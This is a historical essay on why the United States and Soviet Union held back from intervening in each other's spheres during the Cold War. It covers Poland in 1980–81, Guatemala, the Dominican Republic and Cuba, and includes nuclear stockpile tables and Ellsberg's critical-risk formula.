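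The leaders of the Warsaw Pact met in Moscow on 5 December. Stanisław Kania, the new Polish party leader, later recalled telling Brezhnev that an invasion would set off a national uprising. By his account, Brezhnev answered that the troops would not go in for now, and would not go in without the Poles' agreement. Carter's private message could have influenced this decision, but his public statement and NATO's declaration came after it. Brezhnev and Kania also had reason to use the troops as a threat against Solidarity, and Kania had reason to remember his own role in stopping them as decisive.

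Washington had learned from 1968, and Carter spoke out before any troops moved. He publicised Soviet preparations for an invasion, which gave the Poles time to get ready and made a surprise attack impossible. But neither he nor his allies threatened to fight, so Moscow kept its free hand over Poland throughout the crisis.

### What the Politburo said a year later

For the next twelve months Moscow pressed the Poles to crush Solidarity themselves. In April 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, and Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, secretly met Kania and the prime minister, General Wojciech Jaruzelski. The Soviets grilled the two Poles about their weakness and pushed them to introduce martial law, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *The Politburo Discusses Solidarity*. In October Jaruzelski replaced Kania as party leader.

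The best evidence on why Soviet troops stayed out is the Wilson Center's *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* (1981), the working notes of a meeting on 10 December, three days before Jaruzelski declared martial law. Andropov said of sending troops, "We can't risk such a step," and added that even if Solidarity took control of Poland, "that's the way it will be". Gromyko, who had argued in 1968 that letting Czechoslovakia go might tempt others, now said that troops could not be sent in. Suslov said that sending them would be a catastrophe.

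They gave several reasons for not invading. Andropov noted that the capitalist countries had already agreed on economic and political sanctions, which would be "very burdensome", and said the Soviet Union had to look after itself first. Suslov thought world opinion would not allow an invasion after all Moscow's talk of peace. Ustinov reported that the Poles had asked Moscow not to send troops.

They spent much of the meeting discussing economic aid. Jaruzelski wanted about 1.4 billion roubles' worth of extra goods, including grain and iron ore, and the head of Soviet planning said Moscow could supply them only by drawing on state reserves or giving Soviet consumers less. An occupied Poland would presumably have needed even more. The planning chief also complained that Poles had refused to clean the filthy ore wagons in which Soviet meat arrived, and had shouted obscenities about the Soviet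 Union.

Western warnings did reach the Politburo, then, and led its members to expect costly sanctions if they invaded. When Andropov, Gromyko, Ustinov and Suslov explained why the Soviet Union should not send troops into Poland, they mentioned neither Western armies nor Afghanistan, where the Soviet army had been fighting since December 1979. The war may still have mattered, because it tied down troops and because Carter had answered it with a grain embargo and a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, which made further sanctions more believable. But the notes do not support treating it as the main reason.

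The prospect of Polish resistance probably mattered most. Poland had more than twice as many people as Czechoslovakia, a large army and an already organised mass movement. Khrushchev had backed down there in 1956. Soviet leaders could reasonably expect the Czechoslovak army to stay in its barracks in 1968, but they could not have been sure that the Polish army would do the same.

Jaruzelski also gave Moscow another way to get what it wanted. Nagy and Dubček had led the changes that alarmed the Soviet leaders, whereas Jaruzelski was preparing to stop similar changes in Poland. This makes Andropov's stated readiness to lose Poland harder to judge, because he expressed it when he had good reason to hope that Moscow would keep the country. Even then, he insisted on protecting the lines of communication to the Soviet forces in East Germany. If martial law had collapsed in a civil war, the Politburo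 might have changed its mind.

### Martial law and its price

On 13 December 1981 Jaruzelski declared martial law. His forces interned thousands of Solidarity's members and killed nine miners at the Wujek colliery. He always said martial law was the lesser evil because the Soviets would otherwise have invaded. The Cold War International History Project helped bring former officials from all sides to a conference in Poland, where they argued over whether he had prevented an invasion or used a false threat as a pretext.

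The dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, whose view appears on Soviet History Lessons, wrote that Moscow was preparing no invasion, that Jaruzelski knew this, and that Jaruzelski repeatedly asked for Soviet troops and was turned down. The notes of the 10 December meeting partly support him. Andropov complained that Jaruzelski was indirectly raising the question of military help, and Gromyko wanted the Soviet ambassador to tell him that no troops would come. But Suslov and Ustinov said that the Poles opposed bringing in Soviet troops. Jaruzelski may have wanted Moscow to promise troops in case he failed, without wanting them to come. Bukovsky's claim that Moscow was preparing no invasion is also too sweeping for the crisis as a whole, because Moscow had made preparations for one the previous December.

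President Reagan, Carter's successor, imposed sanctions on Poland before Christmas and on the Soviet Union on 29 December. He suspended Soviet airline flights to the United States and restricted exports of oil and gas equipment. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to European companies using American technology to help build a Soviet gas pipeline. West European governments, which wanted the gas and the contracts, refused to comply, and he dropped this measure in November. Andropov had worried that an invasion would bring sanctions, and the Soviet Union received milder ones without invading. The quarrel over the pipeline suggests that the allies would have found it hard to keep up the harsher penalties they had threatened.

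### 1989

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, gave up the claim that his predecessors had enforced. In June 1989 Solidarity won almost every seat it was allowed to contest in the Polish parliament, and in August one of its advisers, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, became prime minister. The Soviet Union accepted him. In the Wilson Center's *Continuing Debate*, the historian Mark Kramer defends his finding that Ceaușescu, who had opposed the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, appealed on 19 August 1989 for joint Warsaw Pact action against the new Polish government. Watts dismisses the Polish and Hungarian documents as disinformation, but Kramer also cites Soviet ones and says that Watts offers no evidence. No joint action followed, and by the end of the year communists had lost their monopoly of power across most of the bloc.

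In early December 1989 Gorbachev met President George Bush at Malta and then briefed the Warsaw Pact's leaders in Moscow. According to Watts (2016), who relies on two Romanian officials, Gorbachev proposed to re-evaluate the Pact's occupation of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Ceaușescu objected that only five of the Pact's members had occupied the country, not the Pact itself. The governments of those five members then condemned the invasion.

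Later that month Romanians rose against Ceaușescu. American troops invaded Panama on 20 December. Four days later the American ambassador in Moscow, Jack Matlock, indicated that Washington would not object if the Warsaw Pact intervened to help Ceaușescu's opponents. According to the Soviet record of the conversation, the deputy foreign minister, Ivan Aboimov, refused and told him the Americans could have the Brezhnev Doctrine as a gift.

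## Guatemala, Cuba and the Dominican Republic: Soviet restraint in the American sphere

Aboimov could joke about giving away the Brezhnev Doctrine because the United States had long intervened in its own neighbourhood. It helped overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954 and landed troops in the Dominican Republic in 1965, and both times Moscow protested but did little else. If each superpower left the other's region alone in order to be left alone in its own, Western restraint over Hungary and Czechoslovakia was half of a bargain. Cuba is harder to explain this way, because Moscow armed a communist government there, 90 miles from Florida.

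### One shipment of old guns

Jacobo Árbenz, the elected president of Guatemala, legalised the communist party and began a land reform that threatened the United Fruit Company, an American firm. In June 1954 the CIA sent a small force of exiles into the country under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas. The agency relied mostly on bluff. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its disinformation convinced Árbenz that a large invasion force, including American soldiers, was on the way. He resigned on 27 June.

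Getchell (2015), in *Revisiting the 1954 Coup in Guatemala*, used Soviet party archives to establish what Moscow had done for Árbenz. The Soviet bloc had sold him one shipment of outdated German weapons, which Czech fighters had captured in the Second World War. This was the bloc's first arms shipment to a Third World country, and it probably did Árbenz more harm than good. The Americans discovered it aboard a freighter in May, which reinforced their suspicions of him (The Foreign Service Journal, 2004). When the invasion began, his foreign minister sent Moscow an urgent appeal, which the Presidium saw. Soviet diplomats condemned the invasion at the United Nations, but Moscow sent no further help.

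On 20 June Brazil and Colombia proposed that the Security Council refer Guatemala's complaint to the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body in which Washington had the most influence. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, vetoed the proposal so that the matter would stay in the Council, where Moscow had a vote. Time's *Battle of the Backyard* reported that Lodge, the American ambassador, told him to "stay out of this hemisphere". Five days later the Council voted five to four not to take up the complaint again.

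Getchell gives several reasons for Soviet caution. Stalin's successors were still fighting over power and wanted better relations with Washington. Some of them distrusted non-communist nationalists. A Guatemalan communist leader who went to Prague on Árbenz's behalf came away thinking the Russians knew little about his country. Moscow had diplomatic relations with only three Latin American states, and until the late 1960s it lacked the means to use force so far from home. None of these reasons involves respect for an American claim to the region.

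Other historians have argued that the coup strengthened Soviet leaders' "geographic fatalism", the belief that revolution could not succeed so close to the United States. If so, they had come close to tacitly conceding the region to Washington. Getchell finds that the coup had the opposite effect. Protests across Latin America raised Soviet hopes of drawing the region away from Washington, and in January 1956 Moscow offered it trade. Much of her evidence comes from diplomats, trade unionists and propagandists, who had reason to talk up the region's prospects. But the Soviet premier made the trade offer, so the leadership had evidently not given up on Latin America.

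### The landing in Santo Domingo

In April 1965 rebels in the Dominican Republic tried to restore Juan Bosch, an elected president whom the army had overthrown in 1963. Johnson sent more than 20,000 American troops, the first of whom landed four days after the revolt began. According to the Wilson Center's summary of Gleijeses's *Hope Denied*, they soon controlled the whole country except downtown Santo Domingo. They kept control until the two sides agreed on a ceasefire and a provisional government. Johnson declared that the United States would never again allow a communist government to be established in the hemisphere, a position known as the Johnson Doctrine. Historians still dispute whether the Dominican communists could have taken power.

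On 1 May the Soviet representative raised the matter with the Security Council in a letter, which was still on the Council's agenda for 7 May (UN Security Council, *Conseil de sécurité documents officiels, 20e année, 1203ème séance*, 1967). Paranzino (2025), in *The USSR, Cuba, and the UN in the 1965 Dominican Crisis*, finds that the Soviets used the crisis to challenge American dominance and to present themselves as upholders of international law. They took no military action, but this is little evidence that Moscow accepted an American sphere, because the rebels were not Soviet clients and American troops controlled most of the country before anyone could have helped them.

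### How each power justified itself

Washington prepared its legal case against Guatemala in advance. In March 1954, at a conference of American states in Caracas, Dulles secured a resolution that treated the international communist movement as intervention in the affairs of the Americas. Guatemala voted against it, and Mexico and Argentina abstained. Dulles needed the resolution because the Rio Treaty, the hemisphere's 1947 defence pact, provided for joint action only against outside aggression, which did not cover a home-grown communist party. But if Moscow directed every communist party, subversion counted as outside aggression. Getchell quotes a National Security Council discussion according to which action against it "could not rightfully be described as American intervention". The CIA and the State Department already had instructions to gather evidence of Guatemalan subversion and,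 if necessary, to fabricate it.

Moscow used much the same reasoning in 1968, when it blamed a partly foreign conspiracy and then announced the Brezhnev Doctrine. Both superpowers described a political change inside a small country as a foreign attack, which let them call their own intervention defence. Moscow relied more than Washington on invitations. In 1956 its invitation came from Hungarians it was putting into office, and in 1968 it cited a request that Czechoslovakia's government had never made.

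The superpowers also disagreed about whether the UN or the Organization of American States (OAS) should handle the dispute over Guatemala. The UN Charter recognises regional organisations, and the Rio Treaty required American states to take their disputes to the regional system first. In June 1954 the United States warned that UN intervention over Guatemala could destroy both the UN and the OAS, according to a press report archived in Papers Past. Tsarapkin demanded that the Security Council hear "the victim of aggression", and the UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, also thought that a member state kept its right to a hearing. Two years later the positions were reversed over Hungary, when the United States wanted the UN to take up the case and the Soviet Union objected.

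Keal, in *Spheres of Influence and International Law*, finds that both governments appealed mainly to security needs but also to law. In *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence*, he compares the Johnson and Brezhnev Doctrines and notes that each superpower used its doctrine to claim the rights of a dominant power within a sphere.

The parallel is good but incomplete. Latin American governments had themselves insisted on a strong role for regional bodies when they helped draft the UN Charter in 1945, partly to keep outside powers away. Mexico and Argentina could abstain at Caracas without fearing an invasion. Legal commitments also influenced how the United States intervened. Michael Poznansky's study of American regime change, reviewed in Responsible Statecraft (2021), finds that Eisenhower, Kennedy and Nixon all wanted to avoid appearing to break American promises not to intervene.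 This helps explain why Kennedy sent Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro in 1961, when American marines would have had a much better chance.

### Why Cuba survived

Castro took power in January 1959, quarrelled with Washington and turned to Moscow for trade and arms. In April 1961 his forces defeated about 1,400 exiles whom the CIA had trained and landed at the Bay of Pigs. The next year Khrushchev secretly sent Cuba nuclear missiles that could reach American cities, along with some 40,000 Soviet troops. Kennedy learned of the missiles in October 1962, blockaded the island and prepared to invade. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles under international inspection. In return Kennedy offered not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to remove American missiles from Turkey.

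Kennedy withheld a formal guarantee not to invade Cuba because Castro refused to allow inspectors into the country. The Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan pressed Kennedy for one at the White House that autumn and afterwards described the meeting to the bloc's ambassadors. Radványi's *Report on Mikoyan's Visit to Washington* (1962) relayed his account to Budapest. According to the report, Kennedy asked Mikoyan to tell Khrushchev not to worry about an American invasion of Cuba during Kennedy's presidency. Castro had told Mikoyan that he had no confidence in American guarantees and would rather keep the missiles. The Americans had doubts too, and on 17 November the director of the CIA warned Kennedy that the United States still had a "missiles in Cuba" problem, according to Coleman's *The Missiles of November, December, January, February*. Even so, the United States did not invade Cuba for the rest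 of the Cold War.

Castro had more than two years to build an army and find a patron before the exiles landed, while Nagy's revolution lasted 12 days before the Soviet army attacked Budapest. The Americans had only a naval base in Cuba, at Guantánamo. By October 1962, an American invasion would have meant killing Soviet soldiers, and Moscow also had missiles it could trade away. Schelling's point about commitments abroad applies here, since the Soviet troops made Moscow's interest in Cuba hard to doubt.

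The two superpowers also wanted different things from their small neighbours. Kennedy disliked a communist Cuba but accepted one without Soviet missiles, while the Soviet leaders would not have accepted a non-communist Hungary on similar terms. His terms resembled Stassen's 1956 idea of a neutral Hungary. Kennedy asked Mikoyan what Moscow would do if the United States put missile bases in Finland, and whether people in Leningrad would sleep well. Mikoyan answered that they would sleep as well as people in Armenia did with American bases in Turkey. Each man objected to the other side's missiles near his border, a narrower complaint than a claim to decide who governed the neighbouring country.

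### Evidence of a bargain

Keal sets out the case for mutual restraint in *Contemporary understanding about spheres of influence*. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, one could say that Moscow had only done in Eastern Europe what Washington had done in the Dominican Republic three years before. On this view, each superpower's restraint supported the other's, because a government that fought for Prague could hardly have complained if Moscow fought for Santo Domingo. Later writers make similar claims. Etzioni (2015), in *Spheres of Influence*, calls such spheres tacit agreements between rivals not to try to take each other's client states. O'Rourke and Shifrinson (2022) hold that Europe's Cold War stability depended on an understanding that each superpower would manage its own sphere. Keal had become more cautious by 1983, when he wrote that one could have argued for this understanding "with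 some confidence" a decade earlier.

The most direct evidence that a leader compared the two regions comes from Alexei Adzhubei, a Soviet newspaper editor and Khrushchev's son-in-law, who had a meal with Kennedy on 30 January 1962. In *Alexei Adzhubei's Account of His Visit to Washington to the Central Committee* (1962), he reports that Kennedy struck the table and said he had rebuked Allen Dulles after the Bay of Pigs, telling him to "learn from the Russians" because they had ended their trouble in Hungary in three days. Adzhubei replied that the comparison between Hungary and Cuba was "entirely untenable".

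Adzhubei was writing for his superiors and may have sharpened the story, though he had no obvious reason to invent a remark that likened Cuba to Hungary. If he reported it accurately, Kennedy saw them as the same kind of problem. But Kennedy was envying Soviet efficiency rather than proposing an exchange, and he did not say that the United States had left Hungary alone in order to have its way in Cuba. Adzhubei rejected the idea that Washington had any right to do as it liked there. Within months Khrushchev was shipping missiles to the island, which is hard to reconcile with a Soviet belief that the Caribbean was off limits.

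The clearest reciprocal threat over Guatemala was made by Washington to its own allies. In June 1954 Britain and France were inclined to support UN observers for the area. Dulles (1954) cabled Paris asking that the French delegate take no further action on Guatemala without consulting Lodge. On 24 June Lodge told the two delegations that if they took an independent line in an area vital to the United States, Washington would feel entitled to do the same in Egypt or Tunisia. Britain and France abstained the next day. Lodge had not promised them American support in return, and Eisenhower opposed them when they attacked Egypt in 1956.

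Nothing as explicit is known to have passed between Washington and Moscow before October 1962. Eisenhower's and Johnson's advisers did not give a wish to keep the Soviet Union out of Latin America as a reason for holding back over Hungary and Czechoslovakia. They may have thought it too obvious to mention, but an explanation that works without it is simpler.

One explanation for this restraint is that each superpower was weak near the other's territory. The Soviet Union could not have landed an army in Guatemala, and Western troops had no easy way into Hungary. When Khrushchev found a way to put forces and missiles in Cuba, he did so, and he withdrew the missiles only when the alternative looked like war. This fits the objection in The Ideas Letter's *Spheres of Illusion* that it is unrealistic to expect rivals simply to respect each other's spheres of influence.

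Soviet weakness does not fully explain Moscow's restraint, since Moscow could have sent Árbenz more guns. Resnick (2022), in *Interests, ideologies, and great power spheres of influence*, thinks ideology also mattered. He argues that great powers guided only by material interests would leave a small country to a rival with more at stake there, but that a great power resists doing so for a time when the small country shares its ideology. This would explain why Moscow did more for Castro than for Árbenz, who was not a party member. But Soviet military power also grew between 1954 and 1962, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of ideology from that of military strength.

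Vucic (2024), in *Geopolitical Ruptures*, compares Soviet help for Cuba with the very limited American help for Hungary. He argues that a great power takes larger risks in a rival's sphere when it feels it is losing status and power. If this explains Cuba, the Soviet Union must have felt that way around 1960. It was behind in long-range missiles and quarrelling with China, but it had recently launched the first satellite and was about to put the first man into orbit. Like Resnick, Vucic explains what the superpowers did without assuming a bargain between them.

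Washington came closer than Moscow to accepting its rival's sphere. Some American officials showed respect for Moscow's claim, but the Soviet records on Guatemala and Cuba contain little sign of similar respect for Washington's. In 1962, for example, Mikoyan complained privately to the bloc's ambassadors that China had sent Cuba only petitions. He said China could have helped "without any real risk" by seizing Macao, which Portugal ruled, or two islands off the Chinese coast held by the American-backed government in Taiwan.

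## Comparing the explanations for Western restraint

The records do not show that Washington left Hungary and Czechoslovakia to Moscow in exchange for a free hand in Latin America, so its restraint needs another explanation. Five are plausible. Western governments may have held back because they feared nuclear war, because the Soviet army was stronger in the region, because Moscow cared more about these countries than they did, because no treaty obliged them to fight, or because they preferred a stable division of Europe to a risky attempt to change it. All five explanations fit both 1956 and 1968 reasonably well, so we need other cases to tell them apart.

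### The nuclear balance in 1956 and 1968

The United States had 3,692 nuclear weapons in 1956 (U.S. Department of Energy, *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, 1994) and 29,561 in 1968 (U.S. Department of Energy, *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, 2024). The Soviet Union published no such figures, but CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* gives estimates. *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) has the fullest count of strategic forces, meaning those able to reach the other side's homeland.

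| | 1956 | 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| American stockpile | 3,692 | 29,561 |
| Soviet stockpile (estimate) | 426 | 9,399 |
| Weapons on American strategic bombers | 2,123 | 3,521 |
| American land-based intercontinental missiles | 0 | 1,054 |
| Soviet strategic bombers | 40 | 159 |
| Warheads on all Soviet strategic forces | 120 | 1,713 |

By 1968 both countries also had missiles on submarines. The bomber figures are approximate, because each aircraft's load depended on its mission in the war plan, but the American lead in strategic weapons clearly shrank, from about eighteen to one in 1956 to perhaps three to one in 1968.

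The American lead in 1956 was even greater than the totals suggest. By the end of that April, more than 1,100 B-47 jets could carry hydrogen bombs. The Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on alert, so a surprise attack might have destroyed many of them on the ground. Amory, the CIA official who wanted to bomb the routes into Hungary, was right that the United States might never have such an advantage again. The nuclear balance did not affect what leaders decided, but it may have affected what officials under them were willing to suggest, since nobody is on record making a similar proposal in 1968.

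One reason is that the United States was still exposed to attack despite its large lead. If a tenth of those 120 Soviet weapons had got through, they could have killed more Americans than any previous war. The Soviet Union also had several hundred others for use against Western Europe.

American strategy also made a small war hard to fight. The official history *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1955-1956* (Condit, 1992) describes how Eisenhower's "New Look" emphasized nuclear retaliation and reduced the army. General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, thought this strategy inadequate and argued unsuccessfully against the cuts before retiring in June 1955. In 1956, Eisenhower could have fought the Soviet army in Hungary only by risking defeat on the ground or using nuclear weapons.

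### Prague in 1948 and East Germany in 1953

Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain Western restraint when the communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, because the Soviet Union did not yet have an atomic bomb. The communists had won 38 per cent of the vote in a free election two years earlier and led a coalition government under Klement Gottwald. Twelve non-communist ministers resigned in protest at communist control of the police, hoping to force an early election. The communists responded by putting armed workers on the streets, and on 25 February President Edvard Beneš appointed the government they wanted. The United States, Britain and France responded only with a joint protest.

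The nuclear monopoly gave the United States little military advantage at the time. The U.S. Department of Energy counts 13 weapons in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Norris and Cochran put the number of B-29 bombers able to carry one at 35 in March 1947 and 38 in December 1948. This force could have destroyed some Soviet cities, but it could not have stopped the Red Army from marching into Western Europe. So American officials in 1948 had good reason to fear a major war, even though only the United States had nuclear weapons.

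The 1948 coup in Prague is a weak test for a different reason. Soviet troops had left Czechoslovakia in 1945 and did not return for the coup, so the West had no Soviet force there to fight. Beneš did not ask for foreign help, and an American army would have had to enter a country whose president had accepted the new government.

East Germany is a better test. On 16 June 1953, building workers in East Berlin went on strike over higher production quotas. Strikes and demonstrations spread to hundreds of towns the next day. Soviet tanks helped suppress them, and dozens of people died. The United States then had 1,169 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had about 120 and little ability to deliver them to America.

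Western troops could also have reached the demonstrations easily, unlike in Hungary three years later. American, British and French soldiers were stationed in West Berlin, a short walk away, but they stayed in their own sectors. Over the summer Eisenhower's government supplied food parcels, which East Germans came to West Berlin to collect. Difficult access may have made the decision on Hungary easier, but Washington had also held back in Berlin, where its troops were already close by.

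### What the cases rule out

The table adds four cases in which the United States acted or planned to act more boldly. Whether a country lay inside the Soviet bloc tests the fifth explanation, because a government that wanted to keep the existing division would act only outside the bloc. The entries in the stakes column are judgements.

| Case | Could Moscow hit American cities? | Stronger on the spot | Larger stake | American treaty or troops there | Inside the Soviet bloc? | American response |
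|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague, 1948 | No | Moscow | Moscow | None | Not fully | Protest |
| West Berlin, 1948–49 | No | Moscow | Disputed | Troops | No | Airlift |
| South Korea, 1950 | Barely | North Korea | Neither, in advance | None | No | War |
| East Germany, 1953 | Barely | Moscow | Moscow | None, except in West Berlin | Yes | Food parcels |
| Hungary, 1956 | With a few weapons | Moscow | Moscow | None | Yes | Protest |
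| Cuba, 1962 | With some hundreds | Washington | Washington | Base at Guantánamo | No | Blockade, preparations to invade |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Yes | Moscow | Moscow | None | Yes | Protest |
| Romania, 1968 (not attacked) | Yes | Moscow | Moscow | None | Yes | Warning |
| Yugoslavia, 1968 (not attacked) | Yes | Moscow | Unclear | None | No | Warning, plans to send supplies |
| Poland, 1980–81 (not attacked) | Yes | Moscow | Moscow | None | Yes | Warning, threat of sanctions |

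The most useful comparison is between Prague and West Berlin in 1948, because the two crises began within four months of each other. In both, the United States had a nuclear monopoly and the Soviet army was much stronger locally. Washington accepted the loss of Prague but ran some risk of war to stay in Berlin, so neither the nuclear balance nor the balance of local forces can explain the difference.

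Cuba shows that even a real danger of nuclear war did not always lead to restraint. *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962* gives the United States over 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 300, a ratio close to that of 1956. Kennedy blockaded the island and prepared to invade, while Eisenhower, with a similar advantage, had done nothing comparable over Hungary. Daniel Ellsberg, a strategic analyst who took part in the government's work on the crisis, gives several reasons for Kennedy's firmness in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970). Americans saw the missiles as a direct threat to their lives and believed they had a right to act in the Caribbean. Khrushchev could also remove the missiles without endangering his own government, but Soviet leaders could not have given up Hungary or Czechoslovakia as safely.

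Local superiority mattered in a more limited way, helping Moscow most when the West would have had to start the war. In an early speech draft of 18 October 1956, Foster Dulles said the United States had never wanted to provoke revolts that "vastly superior military forces" would put down, according to *The 1956 Hungarian Revolution*. West Berlin was just as hard to defend, but there the West only had to stay where it was and fly in supplies, leaving Moscow to decide whether to shoot. To help Hungary, NATO would have had to shoot first.

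The lack of a treaty explains even less. The United States had no defence treaty with South Korea when it went to war there in 1950, and NATO did not exist when the airlift to Berlin began. In October 1968 American planners were ready to discuss nuclear war over Yugoslavia, which had no American guarantee. Governments also tend to sign treaties with countries they already want to defend, so Hungary lacked a guarantee partly because the West was prepared to risk so little for it. A treaty does have some effect, because a government that breaks one loses the trust of its other allies. Johnson could truthfully tell his cabinet that the United States had no commitment to Czechoslovakia, so standing aside, which he would probably have done anyway, did less damage to allies' trust.

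### Did the West prefer a divided Europe?

The fifth explanation fits the table best. Apart from Prague, which was only partly inside the bloc in 1948, the United States took large risks only outside the bloc. The Hungarian historian Csaba Békés (2002), in *Cold War, Détente and the 1956 Hungarian Revolution*, argues that this followed from a tacit acceptance of the division of 1945. He separates real East-West crises, such as those over Berlin, Korea and Cuba, from apparent ones. He counts the crises in East Germany, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Poland as apparent because they did not threaten the opposing bloc's interests. In his view, the superpowers lived in "compelled coexistence" after 1953, and the Hungarian uprising conflicted with a Western policy of seeking compromise with Moscow.

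His evidence is strongest for Britain. In May 1953 Churchill told the House of Commons that he accepted the Soviet Union's right to a security zone in Eastern Europe. Two years later Eden prepared a plan for German reunification that would have confirmed the division of the rest of the continent, but the United States found it unacceptable and West Germany vetoed it. Dulles himself noted the difference on television on 21 October 1956, saying that Americans had perhaps been more concerned with liberating Eastern Europe than the British and French, who felt that pressing it too far might bring war.

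Békés is less persuasive about American motives. A government that valued the division of Europe for its own sake would have worried when it seemed to be breaking down, but Dulles was delighted at the end of October 1956, when he thought the Soviet empire was beginning to collapse. His officials wanted the same result with less risk. A member of the State Department's planning staff wrote during the Polish crisis that provoking Soviet intervention might bring many gains but would carry sizable risks, while patience promised "smaller but still substantial gains at virtually no risk".

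The preference for stability is a more convincing explanation for 1968 than for 1956, because it helps explain why Johnson imposed such small penalties on Moscow. But Johnson did not need that preference to decide against war, which Eisenhower had also refused.

That leaves unequal stakes, which distinguish Cuba from Hungary and fit nearly every row of the table. This explanation can become circular, because it is easy to infer a government's stake from whether it fought. The American planning papers of October 1968 help avoid this, because planners ranked Berlin, Yugoslavia and Romania by their importance to the United States before anyone had attacked them, and recommended stronger responses for the more important places. On the Soviet side, Kramer (1999), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, quotes Gromyko telling the Politburo in May 1968 that Czechoslovakia was becoming "a second Romania",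 and that this would be enough to bring down the Warsaw Pact. Kramer thinks such military worries weighed as much as the threat to party rule. Mastny found that Soviet leaders hardly mentioned NATO that month, but both can be right, since Soviet leaders could fear losing an ally without expecting NATO to recruit it.

Korea is the exception. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter in Asia that did not include South Korea, but in June the United States went to war to defend it. North Korea's invasion had made South Korea matter more to the United States. A rival who had read the earlier statements carefully would have wrongly predicted American restraint.

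### Critical risk

Unequal stakes and fear of war work together, because the risk of war a government will accept depends on what it would lose by giving way. Ellsberg set out a way to calculate acceptable risk in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the American military. He imagined a government choosing between launching a nuclear attack and waiting, when the enemy might strike first. Its "critical risk" was the probability of an enemy strike at which the two choices looked equally good. The same calculation applies to a government that must either comply with a threat or resist it, the case he examined in a lecture published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968).

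Suppose that a government can yield or stand firm. If it yields, it knows what it will get. If it stands firm, there is a probability *p* that war follows, and otherwise it prevails. Standing firm is then worth, on average:

(1 − *p*) × value of prevailing + *p* × value of war

The government is indifferent when this equals the value of yielding. Solving for *p* gives:

critical risk = (value of prevailing − value of yielding) ÷ (value of prevailing − value of war)

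The numerator is what the government would lose by yielding, and the denominator is what it would lose in a war. The values represent how strongly a government prefers one outcome to another. Only the differences between them matter, so the zero point on each government's scale is arbitrary.

In an invented example, a distant protector assigns a value of 10 to saving a small country, 0 to letting it go and −990 to war. Its critical risk is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 per cent. A power holding its bloc together assigns 0 to keeping the country, −200 to losing it and −1,000 to war. Its critical risk is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20 per cent. For both sides, war is 1,000 worse than success, but if each thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that standing firm will lead to war, the protector gives way and the other power stands firm.

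The example also suggests why the change in the nuclear balance between 1956 and 1968 made so little difference. Suppose the protector had enough of a lead to halve its losses in a war. Its critical risk would rise from 1 to 2 per cent, still far below 20. To reach 20 per cent through damage limitation alone, it would have to reduce those losses from 1,000 to 50, a cut of 95 per cent. It could get the same result with no change in its weapons if yielding became much worse for it, with a value of −190 instead of 0. A treaty, or troops stationed in the country, can have that effect, which is roughly how West Berlin differed from East Berlin.

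Other explanations for Western restraint also fit the formula. A government that likes the existing division of Europe sees less to gain by prevailing, and one that expects gradual change, as the State Department planner did, loses less by yielding now. Either view lowers the critical risk. Local Soviet strength instead made war more likely if the West tried to interfere.

The formula does not justify every kind of inaction. Even a government with a critical risk of 1 per cent could have made the offer of Hungarian neutrality that Stassen proposed, because the offer carried so little risk of war.

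### What the formula leaves out

Nobody in Washington did this arithmetic over Hungary, and officials might not have acted on it if they had. Ellsberg reports in his 1970 paper that many of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban crisis later turned out to have put the risk of nuclear war at around one in three. If they meant it and still favoured standing firm, the formula implies they thought leaving the missiles in Cuba would be at least a third as bad as a nuclear war. That is hard to believe. More likely, they had not connected their estimates with their advice. Ellsberg, who had come to doubt that the risks were worth taking, thought it irresponsible to press on while believing the risk was that high.

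The formula also takes the probability of war as given, but in a crisis each side has to estimate it from what it knows of the other. On 26 October 1956 Eisenhower feared that Soviet leaders might start a global war in desperation, but four days later the Presidium voted not to use force even in Hungary. A government can also try to change the other side's estimate. Schelling, in a passage reprinted by Isegoria, compares this to people who cross a busy street against the lights and make trucks stop for them. The pedestrian would suffer far more in a collision, but the driver will still stop if he believes the pedestrian will keep walking.

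Domestic politics is missing too. Ellsberg objected in 1970 that strategists wrote about conflict as a duel between a president and a single opponent, and so left out parties, publics and rival departments. He had Vietnam in mind. Johnson could not threaten Hanoi clearly in 1964 because he was promising American voters to stay out of a large war, and North Vietnam's leaders could see that. Eisenhower faced similar pressures over Hungary. He was two weeks from an election, and Stassen, Dulles and the Joint Chiefs each wanted to tell Moscow something different about neutrality. No single set of values describes all of them. Ellsberg thought such divisions also made clear signals much harder to send or read than strategists assumed.

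The Vietnam War also tests the idea of unequal stakes in a direct contest between a superpower and a small country. North Vietnam's leaders had a far higher critical risk, in Ellsberg's terms, than Khrushchev had in Cuba, because they saw the struggle as vital. They had no nuclear weapons, but American bombing did not make them give in.

A higher critical risk does not guarantee success either. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, modelled a nuclear crisis as a series of moves in which neither side knows how determined the other is. He used the model to show inconsistencies in several earlier analyses that had concluded that the more determined side prevails. In the invented example, the protector might stand firm by mistake because it underestimates how much the other side cares.

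### Did Moscow take restraint as permission?

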